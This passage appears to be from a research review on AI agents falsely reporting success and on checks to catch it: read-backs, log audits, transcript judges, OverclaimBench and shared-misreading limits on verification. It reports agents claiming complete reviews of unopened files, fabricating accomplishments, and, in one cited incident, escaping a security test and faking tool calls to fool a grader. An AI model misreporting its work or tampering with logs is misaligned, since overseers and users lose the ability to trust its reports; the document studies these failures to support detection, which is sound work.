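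False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

A person reviewed 200 of the labelled failures and agreed with the phrase-matching in 91.5% of cases. But the phrases don't show which part of the task went wrong. If an agent cancels a booking against the airline's policy, "your booking has been cancelled" matches the database even though the task has failed. The method would label this a false success, and a read-back would only confirm the cancellation. So we can't tell from these figures how many false successes a read-back would have caught.

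For AppWorld, Advani used the status each agent recorded when it finished. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success", so Advani excluded them, along with runs that stopped without recording anything. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the remaining 1,879 failures, the agent had recorded success. The two remaining designs reported success 2,014 times, so about 71% of those reports were false.

This is far worse than the 7% in tau2-bench, but the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder) are much older, dating from 2023 and 2024. The tasks and agent designs also differ, so the two figures don't show whether one type of agent is more honest than the other.

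### Agents that looked but changed nothing

Advani trained a classifier on the sequence of calls each agent made in the AppWorld runs. The strongest predictors of a false success were repeated requests for data, such as fetching a list of Venmo payments several times, followed by a report of completion. Repeated attempts to place an order predicted an honest failure. Many agents apparently looked up the information they needed, changed nothing, and reported success. When a task requires a change, comparing the state before and after would expose this.

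False successes made up the largest share of failures on easy tasks, at 88%, compared with 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents made an average of 23 calls before falsely claiming success and 37 before admitting failure. On the hardest tasks, they averaged 51 calls before a false claim and 34 before an admission, so stopping early can't fully explain false successes.

The share also varied by app, from 65% of failures for Amazon to 94.5% for Spotify. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires a concrete change, such as an order, and that the Spotify tasks mostly involve reading. A before-and-after comparison won't help with a task that only asks for information, since nothing should change. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* checks such tasks by comparing the agent's answer with a known correct one. An agent in ordinary use has no known answer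 to compare against, but it could repeat the query in a different way.

### Why telecom was different

In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the phone, only 15 of the 442 failures were false successes. Perhaps the customer corrects the agent before it can close the case, or the agent learns from the customer's answers that the problem remains.

Ambiguous labels can't explain the difference. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the airline figure. But the telecom tasks differ in other ways. They involve fixing faults rather than changing orders and bookings, and agents failed 11% of them, compared with 22% in the other two domains. An unsolved fault may also lead to a transfer to a human, which counts as an honest failure. Running the same tasks with and without letting the customer see the phone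 would help separate these explanations.

### Judging from the transcript

A company might try to catch false successes by having another language model read each transcript. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with several prompts. Some prompts included a checklist, and others left out the agent's closing message or all of its prose.

The results use AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best result in any setting was 0.64, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the expected actions, but none scored above 0.632 with it.

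Confident wording seems to have been part of the problem. Three of the judges scored failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher on completion when the agent's closing message was confident than when it admitted failure. All of these judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Simple text classifiers, which learn from the frequency of words and word pairs, scored about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen in training, so the transcripts contain useful clues that the judges missed. But a classifier learns the phrasing that tends to accompany failure in one setting. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the score dropped to about 0.69 or lower. The classifier also doesn't check the database, so an agent that changes its phrasing could fool it.

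Advani reports a much larger advantage for the classifier in practical use. If each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. However, the precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. At that rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes.

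The judges' best AppWorld score, 0.54, is also weak evidence that they judge poorly. That test compared false successes with honest failures, and the judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer is "no" in both cases, so a perfect judge would also score around 0.5.

A checker that can inspect the system has more evidence than one that only reads a transcript. Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that saw only the observations supplied to it. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the judge passed 15.4% of failed runs and VeriCUA passed 7.7%. On OSWorld, which has desktop tasks, the figures were 27.9% and 13.9%. VeriCUA gave no verdict on about a fifth of runs, and these counted as not passed, which accounts for some of the improvement. But on AndroidWorld it also passed more of the successful runs (88%, compared with 70%).

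Access to the system didn't by itself reduce false passes. A third method, in which a model wrote one script per task to inspect the final state, wrongly passed 16.9% of failed runs on AndroidWorld and 25.9% on OSWorld, about the same as the judge without access. A script can query a part of the system that doesn't show whether the task was done, whereas VeriCUA explores the system first and uses each finding to decide what to inspect next.

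### Reaching a goal and knowing it

An agent can also reach the goal without noticing. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 20 models acting as robots in simulated houses, doing tasks such as turning on a lamp. Each model saw only what was in front of its camera and received no message about whether an action had worked. It had to end with a report, such as "success" or "off". The researchers recorded how often the goal was met at the end, and how often it was met and the model reported it correctly.

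Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both reached the goal in about 40% of episodes. Doubao also gave a correct report in 37% of episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it kept acting, mostly moving around the house, until it ran out of steps.

Claude Sonnet 4 tended to make the opposite mistake: it reached the goal in 25% of episodes and falsely reported success in 70%. For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any relevant object. This resembles the AppWorld agents that only read data. The models may have misjudged the scene or used the report just to end the task.

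An agent that looks at the state can still misread it. In some tasks, the agent only had to find out an object's state, such as whether it was on or off. GPT-5.4 reported the state correctly in 72% of these episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 46%.

Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was out of reach or something was blocking their path. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 14 points more often, and its correct reports rose by 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correct reports rose by less than one point. Knowing that an action failed can stop an agent from making a false claim, but to report success correctly, the agent still has to complete the task and recognise that it has done so.

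In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) made it easier for a simulated robot to check its surroundings by giving it a tool that returned a text list of nearby objects and their locations. When the task was to swap a mug and a cube, DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 runs but reported success in all of them. The researchers ran a heavily compressed version of the model, which may have made it less reliable. Some models refused to start the swap because they treated it as already done. Checking where the mug and cube were would have corrected this error.

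The system also saved each report, with the agent's own verdict, to a memory that the robot could search in later runs. If the agent had wrongly judged a failed run a success, the robot could later retrieve that run as an example of success. Memory had no consistent effect on how often the robots succeeded, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that these false labels are part of the reason.

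## Comparing the report with the record of what was done

A read-back can show whether a refund reached the right card, but not whether an agent read 40 files, because reading a file doesn't change it. The evidence for claims like that is in the log of the agent's tool calls. The agent, or a program in the harness, can compare the draft report with this log before the user sees the report.

### Splitting a report into claims

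For example, a user might ask an agent to review the 40 files of a payments program for security problems and fix any it finds. In its draft report, the agent writes "I reviewed all 40 files and the tests pass". To check this, the agent splits the sentence into separate claims, looks for the tool call that supports each one, and deletes or qualifies any claim without support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the log contains | Result |
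|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looked at every file | Some content from all 40 | 26 files opened in full, a search for "password" that returned lines from 5 more, and only the names of the other 9 | False |
| It reviewed every file | The full text of all 40 | The full text of 26 | False |
| It ran the tests | A test command and its output | One run, in which 112 tests passed | Supported |
| The tests pass on the finished code | A passing run after the last edit | An edit to the refund code after the only run | Unsupported |

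The agent could accurately write, "I read 26 of the 40 files and searched the other 14 for the word 'password'. The tests passed before my last edit, and I haven't run them since." That fixes the report, but the user still doesn't have the review they asked for. If there is time, the agent should read the other 14 files and run the tests again.

An agent can easily make an honest mistake when it reports that the tests pass, because they did pass at one point. *Assay* (2026), a system for keeping evidence about AI-written code, treats a claim as stale once the code it refers to has changed.

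A sentence can match the log and still mislead readers. If the agent had written "I searched all 40 files", the log would fully support it, but most readers would think the agent had reviewed them. So the check also has to start from the request and identify which of the 40 files the agent never opened. A short program can do this by comparing the list of requested files with the list of opened files.

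### Matching claims to evidence automatically

Other claims are harder to match, especially in a long run with hundreds of tool calls. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that does the matching for a human reviewer. The tool runs alongside a coding agent and copies every message, command and output. A language model then groups these records into steps and adds labelled links between them. For example, a "supports" link joins a test run to the claim that the code works, and a "checked by" link joins an edited file to the test that covered it. The reviewer can follow the links from a sentence in the report back to the original output.

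In one of the two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. It looked at how the library's other functions handle missing points only after its first tests had passed, and then added a safeguard and a test for it. The final message reported one passing run, but the links showed that the first run had covered the main behaviour and a later test had covered the safeguard.

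The copied records are reliable because ordinary software makes them, but the links are a model's interpretation and can be wrong. Kim and colleagues present them as an aid to review, and their case studies don't measure how often the links are wrong.

A study of written claims gives some idea of the likely error rates. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, had an AI agent compare 2,335 claims from fact-checking datasets with the evidence for each. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had missing, mixed or contrary evidence (89%), but also 295 of the 900 that the evidence supported (33%). At the same rates, only about 23% of the flags would be right in an agent's report where nine out of ten claims were sound. Tool logs may be easier to check than newspaper claims, so the share of correct flags could be higher.

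How well a checker performs also depends on how much of the log it reads. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested whether a model could find rule violations from a condensed record of each run. On computer-use tasks, a checker scored 0.896 with the raw log and 0.770 with a written summary. The missing evidence was mostly in file contents and command outputs, which make up most of a log and which a summary is likely to leave out.

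### Search agents that stop before checking every condition

An agent can also keep a list of what it has verified while it works. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, studied this with agents that answer questions by searching the web. Each question had at least three separate conditions. For every possible answer and every condition, a language model recorded two things:

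- the evidence so far, as satisfied, refuted or unknown;
- the agent's apparent belief, as affirmed, denied or not addressed.

An answer is "underverified" if the search results don't establish every condition, even if the answer happens to be right. Ko and colleagues found four ways that agents end up with one. Take an agent looking for a hotel that has a pool, accepts dogs and is within a kilometre of the station:

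| Pattern | What happens with the hotel |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The agent states that the hotel accepts dogs, but no search result mentions dogs |
| Overlooked refutation | A result says that the pool has closed, and the agent doesn't rule the hotel out |
| Stagnation | The agent repeats similar searches without learning anything new, then stops |
| Premature exit | The agent answers without ever considering the distance to the station |

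Ko and colleagues then gave the agents LiveLedger, a running list of the evidence for each condition. They tested it on 215 questions with three agents. Two used ReAct, a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls, and the third was Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for long searches.

| Agent | Correct answers | Underverified answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, 20-billion-parameter model | 36.3% | 62.8% |
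| With LiveLedger | 41.4% | 57.7% |
| ReAct, 120-billion-parameter model | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| With extra search turns | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| With LiveLedger | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| With LiveLedger | 58.9% | 51.4% |

Making the larger ReAct agent search longer reduced underverified answers almost as much as the list did. The list stood out more for improving accuracy, perhaps because the agent could see from it when to give up on a candidate and try another. Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent to begin with, gained little.

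The 49.8% may be somewhat too favorable. The same model kept the list for the larger agent and judged whether answers were underverified, so the list and the judgements could share mistakes. However, people who reviewed a sample of the judgements found them 93% accurate, and a different model graded the answers.

### OverclaimBench

The largest controlled test of agents' claims about their own work is OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tasks that Smyth and colleagues built to measure overclaiming. The tasks were feasible, with no broken tools or missing files. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files and asked agents in the prompts to say how they had scoped their review.

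| Task | Files that count | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of a cloud infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Turn a software team's backlog into a sprint plan | 519 | 3 |

Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line harnesses, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The largest set of files filled 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so these models had room for all the material.

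A program counted a file as touched if a tool had returned at least one line from it that appeared in no other file. This rule is very lenient, because a search that returned one such line was enough. A language model then read the agent's final reply, any saved report, and the list of untouched files, and classified what the agent had told the user.

| Model | Runs | Left a file untouched | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
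|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
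| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| **All** | **1,140** | **774** | **152** | **213** | **409** |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these 774 incomplete runs, the agent falsely reported a complete review, and in 27.5% it did not mention the untouched files. Reports were therefore misleading in 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs.

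Smyth and colleagues don't report how many of the 366 runs that touched every file also claimed a complete review. Even if all of them did, about 53% of the claims of a complete review would be false. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Its agents clearly claimed completion in 717 closing summaries, and 233 of those (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

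Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 modules of the payments service and "not a sample", although it had never opened 46 of them. In another run, though, Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap".

The omission in GPT-5.6-terra's report on the payments service is harder to catch. The agent truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. A claim-by-claim audit would pass that statement, so a reviewer would find the omission only by comparing the request with the log.

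### Missed defects

Smyth and colleagues also checked whether each report identified the planted defects. They counted each defect once for every run that could have found it, so one run contributes up to four defects to the denominators.

| What the agent did | Defects it could have reported | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 1,055 | 342 (32.4%) |
| Left a gap and didn't mention it | 650 | 273 (42.0%) |
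| Left a gap and claimed a complete review | 1,237 | 720 (58.2%) |
| Left a gap and admitted it | 478 | 367 (76.8%) |

Agents that overclaimed missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. They missed defects mostly because they hadn't read the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others. Overclaiming can't be the cause, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more, though many of those admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. When an agent admits a gap, the user knows where to look. About 42% of all the missed defects were in runs where the agent claimed a complete review, so the user had no reason to look again.

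These rates apply to demanding reviews and aren't necessarily typical of all agent work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they designed to stress thoroughness because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The classification of reports seems fairly stable, since the judge gave the same answer all eight times for 91% of the incomplete runs.

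On the other hand, the lenient rule hides some overclaims. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing only 57% of their lines. The run counted as complete because the model had touched every file.

The experiment had no condition in which agents compared their reports with their logs before finishing, so we don't know how many of the 409 false claims such a check would have removed.

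### Why subagents improved coverage but not candour

A main agent can delegate parts of a review to subagents, which are separate model sessions that report back to it. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents in half the runs and forbade subagents in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
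| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file untouched | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, as a share of those incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

Subagents made misleading reports less common overall because fewer reviews had gaps for agents to hide. But when a gap remained, agents were less likely to admit it. Admissions fell from 66 to 12. Most of this drop was in the Claude models, since the GPT models almost never admitted a gap, with or without subagents.

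The better coverage is easy to explain, because each subagent has fewer files to get through. Candour probably fell because the main agent writes the report but sees only what its subagents send back, so it may not know that one of them skipped a file. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges, in a line that Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If this explanation is right, some of these overclaims were honest mistakes by the main agent, and checking the report requires the subagents' logs as well as the main agent's. The experiment didn't test this explanation. The remaining gaps may also have been smaller and easier to overlook.

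### Claims of having checked

A log shows what text reached the model, but not whether the model examined it. This matters most when the model claims to have checked something. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a planted error and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof and described the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file contained that version. It also stated that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

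If an agent reports that it checked each step of an argument in a file, an audit of its tool calls would show only that it had opened the file. One way to make the claim testable is to require the agent to quote the justification for each step, so that a program can search the file for the quotation. The agent would then have nothing to quote for a step that lacks a justification. This wouldn't catch an error in a step that has one, because the model would still have to judge whether the reasoning was valid.

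The agent must also be unable to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and tried ways of altering what the transcripts showed. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. *Assay* protects its evidence by signing every entry with a secret key. In a supervised setup, only the program that carries out the tool calls has the key, and the agent never sees it.

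### Misreported work in real use

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told *Fortune* about a case much like those in OverclaimBench (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). A user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files, flag problems and fix what it could. It reported that it had done all 80 and produced a full report to support this, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, though anyone with the log could check such a claim in seconds.

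*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, using a language model to find episodes where a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes found, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as an agent saying that an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. This is a share of episodes rather than sessions, and a session can contain several episodes or none.

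The study can't count false reports that nobody noticed, or that a developer noticed and fixed without comment. In 91% of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after a developer objected. It did so without an objection in only 3%.

Problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of those that remained. That share may have grown only because other problems declined faster. The mix of tools also changed, with command-line sessions concentrated in the later months. Self-reporting problems appeared in 27% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20% in code editors. Within each group, the upward trend wasn't statistically significant.

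According to Smyth and colleagues, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, found more cheating on METR's hardest agent tasks and documented agents that fabricated their accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. Cheating is a broader category than overclaiming, so these results aren't directly comparable with the rates in OverclaimBench.

### What developers report about their own models

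AI developers now test for some of this themselves and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic, and Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models report scores for "false completion claims".

One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing. Digital Applied (2026) gives the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. But progress on one kind of honesty doesn't guarantee progress on another. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows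 instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

Fable 5's 4.6% contrasts with its result on OverclaimBench, where it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs (74%), probably because the two tests present different kinds of evidence. A failed test leaves an error message in the session that the model only has to pass on, whereas an unopened file leaves nothing, so the model has to notice that something is missing. The agents in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* similarly reported failures honestly when the tool's response flagged them. If this explains the difference, a harness could help by listing the unopened files for the agent just before it writes its report.

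## When the check repeats the agent's misreading of the task

An agent can open every file, run its tests, read back the final state and still have done the wrong job. It relies on the same interpretation of the instruction to do the work and to decide what it should find when it checks. If that interpretation is wrong, the result and the expectation are wrong in the same way, so the check passes.

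An agent can catch a slip more easily than a misreading of the task, because only the slip makes the result differ from what the agent intended.

Agents can misread even plainly worded tasks. *Are They All Good?* (2025) found that the reasoning that models write before they code sometimes misses requirements that the task states outright. In one task, the model had to convert file paths into search patterns but leave existing patterns unchanged, and the model left the exception out of its reasoning. Tests based on the same reasoning would either not cover existing patterns or expect the program to convert them.

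### A refund paid as travel credit

Suppose the customer with the 14 March flight writes only "Please cancel my flight and refund the $240". The airline's system can return money to a card or issue travel credit, and the agent takes "refund" to mean travel credit. It cancels the booking, issues a $240 credit and reports, "I've cancelled your flight and refunded $240."

| Check | What it compares | Result |
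|---|---|---|
| Test written by the agent | The records with a cancelled booking and a $240 credit | Passes |
| Read-back | The customer's account with the credit the agent meant to issue | Passes |
| Action log | Each action in the report with a successful tool call | Passes |
| Self-critique | The draft reply with the request, read the same way as before | Probably passes |
| Original charge | The $240 taken from the card with the money returned to it | Fails, because nothing went back |
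| Fresh reader | The result with the request, read by someone who hasn't seen the agent's reasoning | Fails, unless this reader also takes "refund" to mean credit |
| Question to the customer | The agent's plan with what the customer wants | Exposes the misreading before the agent acts |

The first four checks can show only that the agent did what it meant to do. The original charge is more useful because it doesn't depend on how the agent read the request. But an agent that takes "refund" to mean a credit has no reason to look at the card. Someone else would have to require it to compare the refund with the charge. For example, the airline could have a rule that every refund must match an earlier payment.

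The report's wording, "Refunded $240", hides the misunderstanding because it repeats the customer's own word. If the agent had written "I issued $240 in travel credit", the customer would have seen the problem at once.

A misreading can also make a check fail when the work is correct. If a staff member has already returned the $240 to the card, an agent that looks for a travel credit will find none, conclude that the refund is missing and issue a credit. The customer then has the money twice, and the agent's check passes.

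### Why more checks stop helping

A simple model shows what shared misreadings do to a series of checks. Let

- m be the share of errors that come from misreadings common to every check, so that no check catches them;
- b be the share of the remaining errors that each check misses, independently of the others;
- k be the number of checks.

All the misreadings get through, and so does a fraction b^k of the other errors. The share of errors that k checks miss is therefore

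m + (1 − m)b^k.

The table uses invented values, with m = 0.2 and b = 0.3 in the second column. The third column shows the prediction someone would make from the first check's 44% miss rate if they wrongly assumed that all errors are independent. Of the last two columns, the first halves b and the second halves m.

| Number of checks | Errors missed | Predicted if independent | Missed with b = 0.15 | Missed with m = 0.1 |
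|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 32% | 37% |
| 2 | 27% | 19% | 22% | 18% |
| 3 | 22% | 9% | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 20% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

No number of checks brings the second column below 20%. Halving b helps more than halving m when the agent runs only one check, but halving m helps more from the second check onwards. After three checks, about nine in ten of the remaining errors are misreadings, so a fourth check of the same kind would find almost nothing.

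Real misreadings aren't so neatly divided. A second reader might share some of the agent's misreadings but not others, so m depends on who or what does the checking. The model also assumes that checks never reject correct work.

### How many errors are misreadings

The largest count comes from Turing, which has a commercial interest because it sells training and evaluation data to AI developers. It also wrote some of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) analysed 3,600 runs on the 45 hardest tasks in Turing's own set, using ten combinations of model and harness. In 38.4% of the 2,980 failures that Park attributed to the agent, the agent solved a different problem from the one in the instructions. In 65% of those cases, it ran a check, took the result as a pass and claimed success.

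In nearly half of these misreadings, the agent applied the right calculation to the wrong set of things. In a clinical task, for example, it applied the correct rule for identifying medical events that emerged during treatment to the wrong group of patients. It then checked the output against its own understanding of the rules and declared success.

Park found that agents ran a validation command about as often in successful runs (76.4%) as in failed ones (76.8%), so whether an agent had run a check didn't indicate whether its result was right. These figures don't distinguish checks that passed from checks that found an error, so they don't show that the checks' verdicts were worthless.

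The 38.4% figure merits further study, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the general rate. All 1,143 misreadings came from 18 tasks, and reviewers had identified the trap in each task in advance. Different traps would have given a different share.

In the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, who have less of a stake in the answer, the code and the agent's expected values shared an error or an untested assumption in 28.5% of failed submissions. The rate ranged from 16% (11 of 68) for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43% (16 of 37) for Kimi K3. This category is broader than misreading, since it would also include using the same wrong formula in both the code and the expected values.

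Kimi K3 clearly misread one of the tasks it failed, which was to calculate the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms permanently. It misinterpreted one of the material parameters, then used the same interpretation to work out the expected results for its own tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the researchers' five checks.

Kimi K3 solved the same task correctly in six of its ten agent runs, so it could evidently read the specification correctly. A second attempt that started from the specification would have had a good chance of producing a different stress, which would have shown that something was wrong. Further tests in the original run would probably have repeated the mistake.

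Both studies' figures describe errors that survived the agent's checks. Misreadings survive more often than slips, so neither figure is an estimate of m. In the example with m = 0.2, misreadings make up 20% of all errors but 45% of those that get past one check.

### Tests written with the code in view

A model can also pick up a wrong expectation from its own code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tested this with five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, on three sets of Python problems. They had each model write ten programs per problem and kept the faulty one that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests. The same model then wrote tests under different conditions. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

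When the model wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, it detected about 14% of the faults. When it started afresh with only the task description, it detected about 25%. The other conditions also did worse than the description alone:

| What the model worked from | Detection compared with the description alone |
|---|---|
| The earlier conversation, including the faulty code | −11.7 points |
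| Description and code | −13.2 points |
| Code alone | −15.1 points |
| A summary of the code, written first | −15.5 points |
| Code, with step-by-step reasoning | −13.4 points |
| Code, with questions to verify its draft tests | −13.4 points |

Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points, so the models seem to have taken the expected behaviour mainly from the code. This happened with reasoning models as well as others. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than a full description with the code, by 11 to 14 points on the one set of problems where Konstantinou and colleagues tried them.

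Tests based on the description alone detected more faults than the other tests, even though they often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently. Neither the number of tests nor coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, explains the difference. The models often wrote more tests when they could see the code, and coverage was similar across most conditions. The likely reason is that the other tests reached the fault but expected the wrong answer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work, where models that saw buggy code wrote tests that required the buggy behaviour.

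Checking in a new conversation left about three quarters of the faults undetected. The researchers had deliberately kept faults that were hard to find, so this is weak evidence about ordinary bugs. A new conversation removes the influence of the code, but the same model still reads the same description and may misunderstand it again.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. One proposal for making critical software reliable was to have several teams write the same program independently, run all the versions and take the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong on the same input.

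In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write a program from the same specification, without talking to one another. The program had to determine from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused the majority of the shared failures.

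Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models in five harnesses to write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random tests. They then ran those 48 programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

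Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. Part of the task is to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The agents often calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5. A program with this error would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

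The error appeared in all three languages and in programs produced by tools from different developers. An agent that made this error and then tested its program against its own idea of the right circle would not detect it.

Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the single-program average came from one very poor program with 10,469 failures, which the other two programs in a group easily outvote. Voting was much less effective against the common error, which sets the floor in the model above. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, apparently because two of their three members had the same mistake.

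Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit across 224 programming-contest problems and 12 models. They compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement that independent failures would have given:

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, all combinations | Share when one model wrote every program |
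|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 27% |
| 5 | 44% | 24% |

Using five programs instead of three added almost nothing. Mixing models helped, but changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

These programs may have failed together for reasons other than misreading. Some inputs are harder than others, but the calculation treats them as equally hard. Contest problems also have unusually precise instructions. But when Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand, they found that even programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

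### When the check rejects good work

The studies discussed so far concern checks that accept incorrect work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) also measured how often checks reject correct work. They gave 19 models 222 tasks from existing benchmarks and asked them to write programs that would pass or fail any solution, rather than solve the tasks themselves. The models had only the instructions and environment that a person doing the task would have.

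The researchers then ran these checks on 4,993 hidden solutions. The 1,566 valid ones included alternative ways of doing each task, and the 3,427 invalid ones included near misses, incomplete work and attempts to trick the check.

Depending on the model, the checks accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall balance in the standard harness, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Averages across the models varied a lot by type of task:

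| What the check had to judge | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2% | 85.8% |
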